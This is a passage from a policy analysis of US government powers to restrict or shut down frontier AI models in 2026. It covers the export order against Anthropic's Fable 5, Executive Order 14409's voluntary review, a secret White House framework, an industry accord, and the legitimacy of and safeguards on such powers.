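| 20% | $200 million | Shut down | Shuts down | Shuts down | Shuts down |
| 14% | $140 million | Shut down | Leaves running, losing $40 million | Shuts down | Shuts down |
| 9% | $90 million | Leave running | Leaves running | Shuts down, losing $10 million | Shuts down, losing $10 million |
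| 6% | $60 million | Leave running | Leaves running | Leaves running | Shuts down, losing $40 million |
| 2% | $20 million | Leave running | Leaves running | Leaves running | Leaves running |
| **Total loss from mistakes** | | **$0** | **$40 million** | **$10 million** | **$50 million** |

The rule does better once the bias exceeds $40 million, because the official then also shuts down the model with a 6% risk. Below $40 million, the official does better, because the benefit of the official's knowledge outweighs the harm from the bias.

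The result depends on how good the test is. If the test missed the 20% alarm too, the rule would lose $140 million. Even an official who shut down all five models would lose only $130 million, so the official would do better however strong the bias. Supporters of triggers therefore need a good test as well as a reason to distrust officials.

Favouritism also causes losses. If a friendly company owned the models and the official valued protecting it at more than $40 million, the official would leave the 14% model running, which is the same error that results from following the rule.

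Court review can improve on both rule-based triggers and executive discretion. A judge might be unable to tell a 9% risk from a 10% risk but still see that 6% is too low to justify a shutdown. If that judge could cancel bad orders immediately, a biased official would never cause more than $10 million in losses. The advantage shrinks with each day of delay, because users bear the cost of the shutdown until the judge rules.

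The example leaves out the effect on everyone else. In the Pentagon case, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI's risks. If researchers stop reporting dangers for fear of angering officials, the government loses some of the information that made its judgement better than a rule. Including this loss would lower the level of bias at which the rule does better than judgement.

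### How officials can abuse a rule

Lawmakers can write a general rule to fit one company. After Disney criticised a Florida law on teaching about sexual orientation in 2022, the state legislature voted to dissolve a small group of old special districts, including the one Disney controlled around its theme parks. The legislature later let the governor appoint that district's board. Disney sued for retaliation, but a federal judge dismissed the case in January 2024, holding that a company cannot challenge an otherwise constitutional law by pointing to the motives of the legislators who passed it. Disney later settled.

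Legislators could do the same with AI by setting revenue and training-cost thresholds that only one developer exceeds. Under the Florida judge's reasoning, that company might find a statute harder to challenge than an angry order like Hegseth's. The Constitution forbids laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. But in 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a ban on federal agencies using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, because it saw the law as protecting government computers rather than punishing the firm.

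Officials can also retaliate by enforcing a fair rule selectively. If two companies' models both meet a permissive trigger, an official could suspend only the one made by a critic, then say that the law plainly allowed the suspension. The Supreme Court accepted a similar defence for arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019). If police had good grounds for an arrest, a claim of retaliation generally fails unless the person can show that police usually do not arrest people for the same conduct. If courts treated triggers the same way, a company would have to find a rival that had met the trigger but had not been suspended. It might never learn of one, because companies' incident reports are often confidential.

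A Secretary could use the AI Kill Switch Act's yearly revisions to bring a critic under the law or to exempt an ally. Choosing a new test can have the same effect if officials already know which models will fail it.

### Which safeguards answer which abuse

| Abuse | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating a danger to punish a critic | A written finding based on an assessment by someone outside the quarrel, with quick court review | Officials may choose a friendly assessor, and judges may defer to them |
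| Using a real but minor danger as an excuse for a shutdown | A duty to explain why milder measures would fail | Officials may answer with a standard phrase |
| Enforcing a trigger only against critics | A written decision each time any company meets the trigger, including decisions not to act | Officials may avoid recording that a friendly company met it |
| Drawing thresholds around one company | Thresholds based on tested danger, applied to every developer | The most capable model may really be the only one above the line |
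| Changing definitions during a dispute | Public comment, and a delay before changes take effect | A delay also slows changes that a new danger requires |

The 2010 law already contained the first two kinds of safeguard, and Hegseth's department followed neither properly. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the memo came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but in his letters he only asserted that none was available. These failures did not stop the designation in March, though they helped Anthropic in court five months later. An AI law could make such safeguards work earlier if orders took effect only after officials had attached the assessment and explained why they rejected milder measures.

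A mandatory trigger deals with selective enforcement more directly, because the official must act against allies too. But the trigger needs an outside test or panel, which the device-recall power lacks, and the official must not be able to dismiss panel members for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

Congress could also forbid particular kinds of retaliation. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would prohibit the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms. A judge could enforce such a specific ban fairly easily if officials admitted their reason. If they said instead that they no longer trusted the company, as the Pentagon eventually did, the judge would still have to decide whether to believe them.

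## Legitimacy: secret criteria, private settlements and who should hold the power

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours because refusing could have brought criminal penalties, but its compliance doesn't show that the order was legitimate. An emergency restriction is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it even when they think officials have misjudged the danger. That usually requires legal authority, stated reasons, a hearing, equal treatment and someone who answers for mistakes. In 2026 the US government restricted models both by order and by request, and neither method met these conditions well.

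| Condition | The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Requests to limit a release |
|---|---|---|
| Authority granted by law | An export statute that may not cover remote use | No specific authority, only the company's agreement |
| Reasons | Legal grounds, but no published facts | Anonymous remarks to reporters |
| Hearing | Phone calls before the order, private talks after it | Private talks |
| Equal treatment | One company, though other models found the same flaws | No published standard to compare companies against |
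| Someone who answers for mistakes | Lutnick signed, but the law blocks ordinary court review | Often no signed decision to challenge |

An emergency can excuse officials from giving reasons and a hearing beforehand, but they must still provide both afterward. Drug law, for example, lets the government suspend a drug immediately but then requires an expedited hearing. Months after the June order, the Commerce Department had still not published the facts behind it.

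The day after that order, Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objected to officials singling out Anthropic's models and treated the episode as a case of arbitrary power. Fable 5 may have been more dangerous than its rivals, which would justify treating it differently, but outsiders cannot check this without a standard. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's similar complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

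### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary review of new models:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is covered, after consulting other officials.
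3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had until August 1 to design this process. The Commerce Department, which contains both BIS and CAISI, had only a consulting role. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, but the final version cut this to 30 after companies argued that the longer period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

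The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of other gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems could attract attackers.

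The classified threshold determines which models the government may review early. The order does not set a threshold for restricting a model or specify what officials should do if a review finds something alarming. Even a company that knew its model's score on the benchmark would not know whether it faced a shutdown.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

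The next day officials showed it to more than ten AI companies at a closed meeting. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, gives the fullest account. The framework applied only to closed models, and Trump's advisers told the companies that they would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so calling the framework "final" may have been premature. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the work with Bessent and Lutnick, so no single official was in charge.

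Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its standards before the August meeting. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked it to release its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that two Democratic senators were asking how much influence the industry had over the framework. Because it was secret, companies could have softened the rules, or officials could have pressed the companies, without outsiders being able to tell.

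By mid-October the framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The September accord

The White House was much more open about its agreement with the companies on September 29. Trump posted the text online after signing it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data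 centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A company that broke it would apparently face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Auditors report to each company's directors, who may have good reasons to take the reports seriously but do not answer to the public. None of the reported commitments concerns when the government may restrict a model. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and Amodei said at the White House that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

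### Whether this is licensing without a statute

The fullest critique of the system's legitimacy is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, all without explicit authority from Congress. His best evidence is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to launch openly before the government asked for a limited preview. In July the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" for a broad release. OpenAI wrote that government vetting of who gets access should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

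Conner also imagines how a president could abuse the arrangement. Officials might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but the choice of partners can be secret, so voters might not find out if it did. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, raises the more ordinary worry that officials could use the review period to impose soft mandates or extract concessions.

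The administration's main published answer is a clause in the executive order, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. This protection is weak. The clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. A company could not enforce either clause, because the order creates no rights that anyone can use in court against the government.

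Still, "licensing" does not quite describe what happened in 2026. A licensing system penalises companies that release a product without permission, and the June order is not a clear example. Anthropic had worked with the government before it launched Fable 5, and officials acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon found afterwards. According to 高, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead describes a system of "soft compliance", in which companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Her description better fits the GPT-5.6 case and Kessler's reminder to companies that BIS has other tools if they stay out of the review.

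A formal licensing system might treat companies better. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, suggests that the present approach could be worse than an "FDA for AI", which libertarians normally use as a warning. A drug company at least knows which agency will decide, can read the governing statute, and can ask for a hearing if the agency withdraws its approval.

### Public criteria and secret tests

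A published threshold lets developers and their customers plan, and it gives a judge a standard for reviewing an order. If the threshold is secret, the judge may have to take the officials' word that they followed it.

A secret threshold is harder to game than a public one and reveals less to adversaries. A good test of a model's hacking ability might include software flaws that haven't been fixed, so publishing the test would directly help attackers.

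The worry about gaming does little to justify hiding the August framework. Officials showed it to the large developers, who have the most to gain from gaming it, and withheld it from customers, researchers and most of Congress. They may have had good reason to keep the benchmark itself classified. But the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) argues that a voluntary, unpublished testing framework won't reassure anyone, and that seems right.

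The Atlantic Council proposes a compromise in which some technical details stay classified but the criteria for restricting a model are public, because "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". The published criteria would cover:

- which abilities lead to a review;
- how severe a problem must be to count as a national-security emergency and not a bug to patch;
- how much notice a company gets before an order takes effect;
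- how it can appeal against the order or get it narrowed.

Only the first two items could reveal anything about American defences to an adversary, and they need not reveal much. The government's worry about models that can break into networks is already well known. Notice periods and appeals reveal nothing about a test, so there is no security reason to hide them.

The compromise works less well for the severity threshold. Suppose the public criterion is that a model "can take over a well-defended network without human help", but the network is secret. Officials could make the network easier or harder to attack, and a developer could not tell whether its model had failed a fair test. The government could let an outside evaluator with a security clearance repeat the test, and show the results to a judge in private. The executive order lets officials decide when to share assessments with developers,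 "as appropriate". If they had to share them whenever they restricted a model, the developer could at least contest its score. A small developer might have no employee with the necessary clearance, so it would depend more on the outside evaluator.

### Private settlements

BIS publishes explanations of many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, but it settled the Fable 5 case in private. A private settlement can be quick, and neither side has to admit being wrong. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, which was probably faster than a contested hearing and an appeal would have been.

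The terms of Anthropic's settlement are fairly well known, but the government has not explained why they removed the danger, so another developer cannot tell which of Anthropic's promises it would have to match. Customers and rivals had an interest in the result but no chance to comment.

Officials could publish a short statement with every settlement, describing the danger, the repair and the test that showed the repair worked. They could leave out the details of the jailbreak. The statement would make it fairly obvious if a promise had nothing to do with the danger, as was probably true of Anthropic's offer of computing power for government research.

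### Who should test and who should decide

The executive order gives the leading role in testing to the NSA, which knows a great deal about hacking. But the NSA also used Mythos itself, and it keeps most of its work secret. Leicht's *Locked Down* attributes the shift of control over AI policy towards intelligence agencies to hurried decisions rather than a malicious plan, but outsiders would have trouble checking the agency's findings either way.

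The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI evaluate models, CISA supply threat information, and BIS restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. This would stop BIS from acting on an assessment the company cannot see. It would also make one body clearly responsible for the evidence, as none was in June. CAISI would need to grow first, because it is short of money and has no confirmed director.

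CAISI and BIS are less separate than they appear, because both belong to the Commerce Department and the same Secretary oversees the evaluators and the officials who act on their findings. A Secretary who wanted a particular finding could pressure CAISI's staff. Congress could reduce this risk by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to send its findings to congressional committees and BIS at the same time.

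Companies might also share less with CAISI if what they disclosed could lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council responds that review thresholds should not depend on what companies volunteer. That would probably require compulsory testing, which the executive order disclaims.

### The case against any shutdown power

Some critics object to the power itself, or at least to creating it now. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to limit AI companies while the government's power to punish them has few clear limits. He considers limits on the government equally urgent, because its power threatens constitutionally protected expression.

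Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. An order against "a model" might apply to its weights, the service that runs it, every product built on it, or software agents already working inside a customer's systems. Shutting off each of these would harm different people.

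Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Supporters of a shutdown power can fairly cite these figures as evidence that the public wants action, but they are much weaker evidence that the public would accept any particular power. Frightened legislators may also write a power that is broad.

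Other critics worry that an off-switch would itself be a security risk. An article in CyberScoop compares a compulsory off-switch with the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government listen in. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip's access system a year later. The article accepts that the comparison has limits, since the chip put the privacy of messages at risk, while an attacker who took over a shutdown control could cut off hospitals or network defenders. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* takes the same worry to its extreme.

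This danger is modest for hosted models, whose providers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June. It would be much greater if a law required agents on customers' own machines to obey a remote command, because each machine would then have a new point of attack.

Even if Congress rejects every new bill, officials can still use export controls as Lutnick did, with no hearing and no expiry date. People who want no official to hold this power would therefore need Congress to take existing power away from the executive, and the president could veto that. Congress would also have to accept that, if a company refused to withdraw a truly dangerous model, the government could only try to persuade it or look for another law to use. The objection from critics who want the object and limits defined first is easier to meet. A statute that settled the questions Klaassen and Frazier raise could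 meet it, and that statute would look a lot like a bounded power.

### Binding standards before release

Others drew the opposite lesson from June. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the episode showed the voluntary approach failing, and that the United States needs the kind of mandatory body that the executive order was written to avoid. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects to letting the developer make the first decision about a risky release.

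The companies disagree. According to 高, Anthropic wants compulsory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block high-risk models, while Google prefers a federally supervised, industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on the models themselves and argue that open-weight models increase competition and strengthen security.

Setting standards before release has advantages for legitimacy. Every developer faces the same published test, and there is time for a hearing because no customer depends on the model yet. Officials who reject a model must also say which standard it failed. Restrictions on open-weight models can do little after release, so it is odd that the August framework leaves these models out.

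But Londoño's worry about government power applies even more strongly here. An official who can retaliate by suspending a model could also retaliate by delaying an application, and every new model would need approval, not only the few that cause alarm. Automatically approving any application that officials haven't decided by a deadline would help with delay, but it could let a dangerous model through.

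Binding standards would not remove the need for an emergency power either. Weeks of testing before the launch of Fable 5 did not prevent the June emergency, and a compulsory test would probably have missed Amazon's jailbreak too. Drug regulators have both powers because some harms appear only after people start using a product.

### Users abroad

Indonesia's block on Grok cut off people in Indonesia, who can at least complain to their own government. The June order took Fable 5 away from users worldwide, most of whom cannot vote in American elections. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open political debate.

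Foreign users have very little protection in American law. Export law blocks most challenges except constitutional ones, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A hospital in France that lost access to a model would therefore have to rely on the provider or an American customer to sue.

The government can reply that no country owes foreigners its most sensitive technology, and that export controls have always affected people without a vote. These are good reasons for refusing to sell a model abroad in the first place, but they are less convincing once foreign customers have bought access and built the model into their work with the government's knowledge.

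Foreign users also happened to benefit in June from Anthropic's inability to check nationality. It meant that Americans lost access too, and American security professionals and members of Congress objected or demanded explanations. If providers learn to verify nationality, the next order may not affect American users, and officials will face much less pressure at home to lift it. The return of Mythos 5 gave some indication of this, because approved American institutions regained access while foreign partners were still waiting.

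Foreign customers can still switch to other suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable* describes alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI if Washington can revoke access case by case. War on the Rocks points out that Chinese models are cheaper and close to the frontier, so each unpredictable pause may push developers and governments towards them. Many of those models are open-weight, so an American order could not switch them off.

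An emergency law could give foreign users some standing without giving them a veto. It could require officials to consider the harm to users in allied countries, tell allied governments the reasons for a restriction in confidence, and let hospitals and network defenders abroad apply for an exemption on the same terms as American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its launch, so at least one ally was equipped to assess the evidence.
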